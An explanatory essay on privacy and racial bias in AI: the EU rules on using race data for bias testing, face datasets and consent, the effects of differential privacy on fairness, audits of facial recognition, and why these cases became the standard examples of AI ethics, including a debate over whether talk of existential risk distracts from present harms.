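Comparing a hiring tool's rejection rates for Black and white applicants requires knowing each applicant's race. Under the GDPR, racial origin is special category data, which an organisation may process only under one of a few exceptions. Explicit consent is one, but applicants may not feel free to refuse a possible employer, and those who agree may differ from those who don't. An employer that follows data protection law cautiously could therefore break discrimination law without noticing. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) treats this as a clash between the two bodies of law.

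The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, dealt with the clash for some companies. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to examine their data for bias and correct it. Article 10(5) let them process special category data for this purpose where strictly necessary, under six conditions that still apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
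- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed this data and why other data wouldn't have worked.

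Some of these safeguards make bias harder to find. Read literally, the fourth would stop a company from showing the data to an outside auditor, even though outsiders uncovered the problems with COMPAS and the hospital algorithm. The fifth may force a company to collect the data again when it updates its software. And the exception doesn't help a company that never recorded race, because it would still have to ask people their race or guess it from their names.

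### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to more organisations, as part of a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities replied in January 2026 that such processing should remain strictly necessary and have a clearly limited scope. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that it restored the strict necessity standard.

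The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July. It moves the exception from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models. An employer that buys a hiring tool can now rely on the exception to test the tool on its own applicants instead of depending on the vendor. The newly covered organisations may use the exception only for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination.

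As of December 2026, the permission is in force, but the same regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including the duty to look for bias. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 4a also doesn't require the newly covered organisations to look for bias. For now, the AI Act doesn't stop a company from skipping bias tests to avoid knowing the results.

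A separate Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR itself. As of 1 July 2026, it still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

The conflict over race data is mainly legal, since comparing error rates is easy once someone has the data. Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by changing who may use the data and how, as they did in July, but they can't make applicants trust an employer with the information.

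### Diversity in Faces and the Atlanta scans

To make face recognition work equally well for everyone, developers need to train and test it on pictures of people from every group. The cheapest source is the web, where people have posted pictures for other reasons.

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million labelled face pictures meant to help researchers make face recognition fairer. IBM took the pictures from a collection of photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr. The photographs had Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a picture on certain terms. In March NBC News reported that people in the pictures hadn't known about this use. IBM offered to remove pictures on request, but it hadn't published a list of the ones in the set, so people had no easy way to find out whether theirs were included.

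In 2020, Illinois residents sued IBM under the state's biometric privacy act, as well as Microsoft and Amazon, which had obtained the dataset. In 2022, a federal judge in Seattle ruled for Microsoft and Amazon because their relevant conduct hadn't taken place mainly in Illinois. That ruling left open whether a company may use people's faces this way to reduce bias.

Google paid people for scans of their faces to build a more diverse dataset, so that the face unlock feature on its Pixel 4 phone would work for people with darker skin. In October 2019 the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors had scanned homeless Black people in Atlanta in return for $5 gift cards. Some contractors told the newspaper that their managers had encouraged them to hurry people through the consent form and describe the scan as a game. Google suspended the work and began an investigation.

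If those accounts are right, a signature on the form showed very little about what people had agreed to. In Atlanta, the people who gave up their privacy also belonged to the group that the more accurate software was supposed to help.

### A face dataset based on consent

Sony's AI research division tried to show that developers could collect a diverse dataset with proper consent. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania.

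Outside companies recruited participants, who submitted pictures of themselves and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. The consent form explained how others would use the pictures and biometric data. The median payment to participants was 12 times the local minimum wage for the estimated time. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn images as far as possible. The team used an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as number plates, then checked every picture by hand.

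The team collected 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each, but kept only 36% of them, so each usable image cost roughly $30. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost another $450,000, and 25 researchers, engineers and managers worked on the project at least part-time over two to three years. Even without those extra costs, a dataset the size of IBM's would cost about $30 million at $30 per image.

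Fraud was one reason for the waste. The team removed 3,848 images because they suspected that the person submitting them wasn't the person shown. They suggest that fair pay may have encouraged fraud, since recruiters offered more for groups that were hard to find. Respecting privacy also made it harder to verify identities. When the team looked more closely at 400 of the remaining people, they found pictures of 14 online and removed those people from the dataset too. Those 14 may have consented, but the result suggests that even this dataset could include a few people who didn't.

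Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test models on eight tasks, such as detecting a face or checking whether two pictures show the same person. The models tended to do best with younger people, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst with people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But the ranking of groups varied by model. One face detector did worst with a group of light-skinned men of African ancestry, and another with a group of somewhat darker-skinned men of European ancestry.

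The detailed labels also helped explain some of the gaps. Three face verification models were less accurate for people who use "she" pronouns, and Xiang and colleagues traced this to greater variation in their hairstyles. A developer could therefore make the model less sensitive to changes in hairstyle instead of collecting more faces from this group. If similar explanations hold for some racial gaps, reducing bias may require less new personal data than developers assume.

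FHIBE has limits as a test, though. Its images are less varied than those in datasets copied from the web, and models did better on it for many tasks, so it may make them look more reliable than they are in use. When the team grouped people by their combination of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, half of the 1,234 groups had nine images or fewer. For test datasets like FHIBE, the conflict between fairness and consent now looks like mostly a question of money. Training takes far more images, and no one has yet shown that getting consent for that many is affordable.

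### Differential privacy

Consent doesn't stop a trained model from revealing something about the people in its data. Differential privacy limits this risk by limiting how much any one person's record can affect the result of training. The usual definition is:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- M is a training process that involves some randomness.
- D and D′ are any two datasets that differ by one record, such as one woman's photograph.
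- S is any set of models that the training might produce.
- ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value is stricter.
- δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

If ε is 0.1 and we ignore δ, adding the woman's photograph can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. If ε is 5, it can make an outcome up to about 148 times as likely. A model may leak much less in practice than these worst cases allow, but a model with "differential privacy" can still have quite a weak formal guarantee.

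Developers usually apply differential privacy to neural networks by changing how they train them. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The software takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, which shows how to change the model to reduce its error on that example.
2. It clips the gradients by shrinking any that exceed a fixed size.
3. It adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients and calculates the average.
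4. It changes the model accordingly.

Clipping and noise both affect rare examples most. A model makes larger errors on unfamiliar faces, so their gradients are larger. Suppose a rare face has a gradient of size 12, a common one has a gradient of size 3, and the limit is 1. Without clipping, the rare face influences the model four times as much as the common one, which partly makes up for its rarity. Clipping reduces both gradients to 1, so the two faces have equal influence. The noise then obscures the signal from two or three rare faces in a batch far more than the signal from 250 common ones.

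Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured this with handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With differential privacy, it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s. Clipping gradients alone or adding noise alone reduced accuracy on the 8s only to 93%, so most of the loss came from combining the two.

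They found the same pattern with people. When they added differential privacy to a model trained to classify faces as male or female on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, it lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces. A model that classified tweets as positive or negative lost more accuracy on African American English. The lighter-skinned faces came from IBM's Diversity in Faces, so this early evidence that protecting privacy reduces accuracy relied on pictures of people who hadn't agreed to IBM's use of them.

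The same groups may also have the most to gain from privacy protection. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite research in which attacks that exploit leaked training data disproportionately affected under-represented groups. A hospital with few Black patients might therefore have to choose between a model that exposes them more than other patients and one that is less accurate for them.

### Recent evidence on privacy and fairness

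Later research supports the general finding, with exceptions. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) trained models on six datasets. Differential privacy reduced overall accuracy on all six and widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. Results on other fairness metrics were mixed, and the gap often widened on one metric but not on another.

An earlier study suggested that developers could avoid the problem by choosing training settings, such as the learning rate, specifically for the private model. Demelius and colleagues found that this helped but eliminated the extra accuracy gap on only one of the four datasets. Trying many settings on personal data also leaks some information about it.

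None of the six comparisons was between racial groups. Three compared men and women, one of them using the COMPAS data. The other three compared people with and without vision difficulties, people with and without glasses, and two handwritten digits. The results are good evidence that differential privacy can affect groups unequally, but they don't show how large a racial gap to expect.

Stanford HAI warns in the AI Index 2026 that privacy gains can reduce fairness. It bases this partly on work by Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), who applied differential privacy to models trained on four face image datasets. Privacy improved on all four, but fairness and accuracy fell, with accuracy down by as much as 33 percentage points in some configurations.

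Stanford HAI also cites *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025), which examined a method that lets institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. In a test with Alzheimer's scans, stronger privacy protection reduced accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% for hospitals with less data. This gap was between large and small hospitals, and would be a racial gap only if the small ones served more patients from minority groups. Two methods that protected privacy with encryption instead of noise kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power.

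A lack of data is only part of the cause. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a mathematical analysis, also traces the unequal effects to clipping and to differences in the features the model has to learn for each group. Collecting equal numbers of faces might therefore reduce the gap without closing it.

Researchers are also trying to give each group equal privacy. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) presents a training method that reduces differences in privacy risk between groups, sometimes with a slight loss of accuracy. In more than 90% of cases, the groups that already had better protection didn't lose any of it. But the method doesn't remove unfairness in the model's decisions.

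Synthetic data made with differential privacy has a similar problem. It can keep overall accuracy steady but often makes results less fair for minority groups, according to *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026). Article 4a allows the use of real data on race only if alternatives such as synthetic data won't work. A company could reasonably argue that synthetic data won't work because it is least reliable for the people whose treatment the company needs to check.

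These conflicts are largely technical. Better training methods, more data and more computing power can reduce them, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy and which patients or applicants will get less accurate results.

### The case against inclusion in facial recognition

The remedies so far aim to make the software work well for everyone. The programmer Nabil Hassein rejected that aim for police use in his 2017 essay *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*. He argued that Black people had no reason to want the state to become better at recognising them, because police already watch and arrest them more than others. On this view, a company that adds Black faces to its training data improves a tool that police will use against Black people.

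This objection would still apply if the software never made a mistake, because a more accurate face search threatens privacy more. Police could also search for people of some races more often than others even if error rates were equal. Xiang and colleagues mention a related concern that collecting more data about some marginalised groups can worsen their "hypervisibility".

The main reply is that errors harm people now. Police arrested Robert Williams because of a false match, and keeping the software inaccurate wouldn't have protected him. Developers can reduce such errors while lawmakers restrict when police may use the software to search for people. Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, measured the software's racial bias and still told Congress in 2019 that it should pause police use of the technology.

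Hassein's argument is stronger against efforts to reduce misses than against efforts to reduce false matches. If software misses a Black man who is in the gallery, the mistake may shield him from surveillance, but wrongly returning his photograph exposes him to more. In the British test, the software could find almost everyone in the gallery and still produce false matches for Black women who weren't in it. Reducing those false matches would spare innocent people without making the police much better at finding anyone.

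Fewer false matches can still lead to more surveillance, because they make facial recognition software easier to defend and more attractive to buy. Suppose police make 300,000 searches a year and one in 10,000 leads to a wrongful arrest, for a total of 30. If a new version halves that rate and police triple their searches in response, wrongful arrests rise to 45. Many more people who did nothing wrong would also have their faces searched.

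The reply therefore depends on whether the limits on use work in practice. Florence's rule on face matches, for example, didn't prevent Osorio's arrest. If lawmakers can enforce such rules, reducing false matches seems clearly worthwhile. If they can't, opponents can reasonably worry that a fairer system will remove the best-known argument against police face searches and leave their other objections unanswered.

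This conflict is about whether the police should have the system at all, so no dataset or training method can settle it. Before lawmakers can ban the system or limit its use, they have to decide what power the police should have over people they can identify from a photograph. In Britain, the Home Office bought its replacement software before setting up the promised safeguards and watchdog.

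## Why these failures became the standard examples

Unequal error rates became the best-known argument against police face searches partly because researchers could measure them without the companies' help. Ease of measurement is one of several explanations for why people discussing AI ethics return so often to facial recognition, racial bias and misused data. Others involve the law, the news, engineers' preferences and the sources that databases rely on. The harms may also be common and serious. Several explanations could be true at once, but some have much better evidence than others.

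### Measurement from outside

Anyone with a suitable set of photographs and an account with the vendor can test a face analysis product. The *Gender Shades* audit did this in 2017 and named the companies whose software did badly on darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 to see how the companies had responded. They retested Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and added Amazon and a small American company, Kairos.

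The table shows the gap between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups. In August 2018, all five companies' products had the highest error rates for darker-skinned women and the lowest for lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
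| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the first results, and the other two named companies took about six months. Error rates in all three companies' products fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

This comparison isn't an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may have improved too. Raji and Buolamwini also chose them for particular reasons, since police were using Amazon's product and Kairos had responded publicly to the first audit. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is direct evidence that the audit influenced them.

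How much a product appears to improve depends on the test. In its own version of the audit, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up audit found 17.0%. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence. All these figures are for guessing a person's sex. A year later, NIST still found large racial gaps in face matching, a different task that has led to wrongful arrests.

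Shareholders who wanted Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the police soon cited *Gender Shades*, as did Kamala Harris, then a senator, in letters to federal agencies. This is direct evidence that an outside measurement gave people an example to cite. Outside measurement explains the privacy cases less well. The public learned about Clearview's database from a newspaper investigation, and testing the software's accuracy would not have revealed where the photographs came from.

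### The companies' retreat from police sales

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon barred the police from using its product, Rekognition, for a year. Amazon still let organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children use it, according to Computer Weekly. Microsoft said it would wait for a federal law before selling the technology to police, The Express Tribune reported.

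The audit was more than two years old by then, so the protests probably explain the timing. Racial differences in error rates were still central to the pressure on the companies. According to the Associated Press article *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition*, civil rights activists and the companies' own workers had objected that the software could misidentify people with darker skin. Amazon disputed the audit's findings.

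Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021 without giving a reason. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. According to leaked documents described in Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, an Israeli military department uploaded the photos that year for analysis. The documents don't establish that the results led to any arrest. Amazon's cloud division said it couldn't see what its customers did with its services, and the Israeli military declined to comment. *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* (Saunders, 2026) reports that a group of Amazon workers has since launched petitions against such sales.

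IBM signed a contract in 2023 to supply Britain's Home Office with a biometrics platform that includes face matching. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that guessed a person's sex, which *Gender Shades* had tested. Microsoft's condition for selling facial recognition to American police remains unmet. Mills (2026) reports in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* that members of Congress reintroduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban federal agencies from acquiring facial recognition and press states to adopt similar bans.

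The named companies reduced the error gaps within months, but six years after the pauses, Congress still hasn't decided whether police may use the software.

### Values that engineers can measure and repair

Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) offers a possible explanation for this contrast. He compared 22 major guidelines and found that privacy and fairness each appeared in 18 and accountability in 17. Engineers already had technical fixes for the most common topics, which he argued are the most easily "operationalized mathematically". A company can equalise error rates or add noise during training, but it has no formula for how much to pay the people who label its data. Only two guidelines discussed hidden costs such as this labour, energy and raw materials.

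Hagendorff's table doesn't fit the argument perfectly. He counted the common good, sustainability and well-being as one topic, which appeared in 16 guidelines, as many as safety. Explainability, which engineers have worked on a great deal, appeared in only 10, one fewer than solidarity.

He also suggested that the emphasis on calculation reflects a male-dominated field. Women made up 41.7% of the identifiable authors, but only 31.3% when reports from AI Now were excluded. AI Now is a research institute led by women, and it paid more attention to social and ecological harms. This is weak evidence about the effect of gender, because AI Now differs from the other organisations in many ways besides who leads it.

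*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about what engineers can measure. The researchers searched computing papers, mostly from January 2017 to August 2023, for ways to measure whether an AI system respects the eleven principles in Jobin and colleagues' review. They found 791 measures in 257 papers. Fairness accounted for 46.4% of the measures, transparency for 21.1%, privacy for 14.2% and trust for 10.6%. The other seven principles, including dignity, sustainability and responsibility, shared about 10%.

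Engineers have more ways to measure fairness and privacy than most other values. But guideline writers don't choose values only because they can be measured. Responsibility and non-maleficence appeared in more of the documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed than privacy did, even though both are among the seven principles with few measures.

Guidelines may also have influenced which measures exist, since a researcher may invent a fairness metric because guidelines demand fairness. But some of the mathematics is older than the guidelines. American regulators adopted their 80% rule for hiring in 1978, and differential privacy dates from 2006. A later version of Hagendorff's argument is that ethicists tend to take up problems engineers are already working on. There is direct evidence of a link between common principles and available measures, though there are exceptions. It is only plausible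 that privacy and bias were emphasized because they were easier to fix.

The available measures may also affect which part of a failure people notice. Rismani and colleagues found that 87.5% of fairness measures assess the model or its output. Such a measure would detect an unequal false match rate, but not an officer's decision to ignore an alibi.

### Laws that already fit

People arrested by mistake can sue the police, and people whose photographs a company copies can complain to a regulator. Lawsuits and complaints produce documents that journalists can report on without deciding for themselves whether anyone did wrong. Someone who labels violent images for low pay may have no legal claim, and a data centre's electricity use may break no law, so these problems are less likely to produce such documents.

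Legal action can turn a continuing practice into a new event that a database can record. Clearview, for example, had been collecting photographs for years, but the OECD's monitor has an entry from October 2025 because noyb filed a criminal complaint that month.

One case can't show how much the law matters overall. A proper test would compare practices that do similar harm but differ in whether an existing law covers them. Until someone makes that comparison, the legal explanation is plausible but has little direct evidence. The FTC stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026. If legal action keeps examples in view, American regulators should supply fewer new examples of racial bias from then on, while privacy cases continue much as before.

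### Victims and news stories

Research on agenda-setting examines how the amount of news coverage affects which issues people consider important. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. The voters' ranking matched the emphasis in the news almost exactly, with a correlation above 0.96.

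A correlation can't show that the news caused the voters' views. Shanto Iyengar and colleagues later tested whether news has this effect by having people watch edited television news for several days. People who saw more stories about a problem, such as weaknesses in American defence, generally came to consider it more important.

Wrongful arrests make good news stories because they have a victim with a name, a family and a clear grievance. Mills' article on the moratorium bill, for instance, highlights two wrongful-arrest suits filed in 2026. Psychologists have suggested that people care more about one identified victim than about many anonymous ones. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave about twice as much to a named hungry girl as to millions of hungry people described in statistics, but a larger replication in 2023 found no such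 effect.

This explanation fits Robert Williams's case much better than Clearview's, since most of Clearview's victims will never know the company has their photographs. It also doesn't match what the news covers. Allaham and colleagues found that articles about AI's harms dealt most often with socioeconomic and environmental risks. If the amount of coverage determined which examples became standard, job losses would probably come first.

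Privacy and race may not be the issues that move the public most, either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about harms that could affect people personally, namely lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Some of the researchers work for organisations that try to mobilise the public, so they were looking for persuasive messages rather than the most serious harm.

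A simple story can also draw attention to a different risk. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence "a very easy thing to talk about", but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. Agenda-setting is well established in general, but it is only plausible that it helped make these cases the standard examples.

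### Repetition and the sources of the record

People who count ethical failures often start from earlier lists. Rismani and colleagues searched for measures of the principles that Jobin and colleagues had identified. The OECD's monitor uses facial recognition as one of its search concepts, and Allaham and colleagues included it in their search terms. These choices are reasonable, but they make the listed topics easier to find than others. This is direct evidence that earlier work affects what later work counts, though nobody has measured the size of the effect.

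Teachers repeat the examples too. In 2020 Casey Fiesler and colleagues analysed 115 syllabi from university courses on technology ethics and found that privacy and surveillance was among the most common topics. Some of the same researchers found that bias was a leading topic across 31 courses devoted to AI ethics at 22 American universities. Both studies sorted courses by topic, so they don't show how many students heard about COMPAS or Robert Williams. It is plausible, but not established, that students who learn about these cases in lectures later use them in papers.

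Papers can mention these failures often without studying them closely. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), a review of conference papers, found that most had commendable goals but didn't examine in depth how AI harms marginalised groups. It recommends more work on concrete uses of AI and on people's experiences of them.

The record also comes mostly from English-language and American sources. Reviews of guidelines can have a similar slant. Hagendorff, for example, acknowledges that his sample favours Western documents and excludes those not written in English. The record's slant is well documented, but its effect on the choice of examples is harder to establish.

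In Allaham and colleagues' news counts for six countries, discrimination and toxicity had a larger share of American coverage than of Indian, while privacy's share hardly varied. This is a rough indication that a more balanced record might make racial bias less prominent without changing the position of privacy. Such a record might also include more cases of discrimination by caste, religion or language, which an American list of examples can easily omit. But all the articles were in English, so the comparison leaves out most of the world's news.

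### Whether the harms are simply common and serious

The simplest explanation is that people cite these failures because they happen often and do real damage. Stahl, Andreou and colleagues (2020) offer some support for this in *Artificial intelligence for human flourishing*. They combined ten case studies, five scenarios and several other analyses, and found that the ethical issues they observed were similar to those in the academic literature. They concluded that the discussion of AI ethics was reasonably broad.

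That result shows that scholars hadn't invented the problems, but not that they gave each one the right amount of attention, because a topic can appear in both the literature and the case studies and still be rare. The study also predates ChatGPT, and people in the organisations studied may have learned from the literature what counts as an ethical issue.

These failures may have become standard examples because they are common and serious. Incident counts support the claim that they are common better for race than for privacy. Racial discrimination was far more common than privacy failures in the early incidents that Wei and Zhou examined, though privacy has a larger share in the OECD's monitor, and a low count doesn't prove that the harm is small. The harm can also be serious, as when a person spent six months in jail for a fraud in a city they hadn't visited.

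Frequency explains less about which examples people have cited since 2022. Deepfakes and fraud now account for far more recorded incidents than mistaken face matches, yet the usual examples have not changed. This could be because courses and guidelines repeat them, or because people judge a wrongful arrest by the state to be worse than most frauds.

### The dispute over emphasis

Some critics say that the focus on privacy and bias crowds out labour conditions and environmental damage. Hagendorff considered it unjustified that guidelines seldom mentioned these subjects. His data show that they were neglected, but not that privacy and fairness displaced them. The longest guideline in his sample, from the engineers' association IEEE, runs to more than 100,000 words and covers 18 topics without discussing either subject, so lack of interest explains the omission better than lack of space.

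Hagendorff wrote that the guidelines also didn't discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, but he found this omission more defensible because the technology was speculative. His claim that they omitted it was not quite right even in 2020. The OpenAI Charter, one of his 22 documents, is mainly about AGI, and another, the Asilomar AI Principles, calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks, meaning those that could kill or permanently disempower humanity.

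Specialists now take such risks much more seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts to choose the three risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. The most common choices were:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%);
- the centralisation of power (23.5%);
- disinformation and influence (22.1%);
- the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%);
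- dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

Neither privacy nor discrimination is among these five. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the leading answer was far from a consensus. They were also judging future risks, and someone who worries most about cyberattacks may still think wrongful arrests are among the worst harms so far.

Critics on the opposite side say that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms that are already happening. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) makes a similar case about robot rights. It argues that ethicists treat uncertainty about whether future AI will be conscious as morally urgent, while they accept the uncertainty of people subject to opaque algorithms.

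*Big bang, low bar* replies to the editorial with a principle from risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to study catastrophic risks. But time and money are limited, and the principle doesn't settle how much attention these risks should receive compared with harms that are certain.

Both sides also tend to speak of "present harms" as if everyone meant the same ones. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords report that warned against letting talk of apocalypse distract policymakers. The nearer dangers it lists are cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, but not racial bias. The article argues that neither framing of AI's risks properly describes the harm to poorer countries, and gives misinformation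 in Kenya as an example. A government could therefore reject catastrophe as a priority and still do nothing about biased face searches.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. But the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk increased investment, more money for AI wouldn't necessarily mean less attention to bias. The paper acknowledges that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms, but argues that their influence probably doesn't come from talk of extinction.

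### Experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the dispute in three online experiments with 10,800 different people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each study, three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's about immediate risks and the third's about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes or their impact.

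The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36* | +0.07* |
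| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. They didn't consistently reduce worry about immediate harms, and in the first study they slightly increased it. In the third study, participants in every group considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones.

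The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which only just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). Study 3 found no such fall, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated several statements about each kind of outcome instead of one. But Study 3 included only Americans, while half the participants in Study 2 were British. An effect limited to Britain would not have appeared in Study 3, though nothing else suggests there was one.

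*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. They are good evidence against one version of that claim, that reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. Hoes was more cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

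The experiments didn't test the effect of seeing such headlines for years. They also measured concern about immediate risks in general, so they can't show whether concern shifted from racial bias or privacy to misinformation or job losses. And they don't resolve the opposite complaint, that a focus on bias and privacy leaves too little attention for labour or catastrophe.

What institutions do may matter more. An editor has limited pages, and a foundation that funds one project can't spend that money on another, even if everyone involved cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the survey results don't establish how these narratives affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

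Stanford HAI's count of conference papers shows increases in 2025 for both fairness and security and safety. Neither field shrank as the other grew, but fairness research might have grown faster if fewer researchers had chosen to work on safety.
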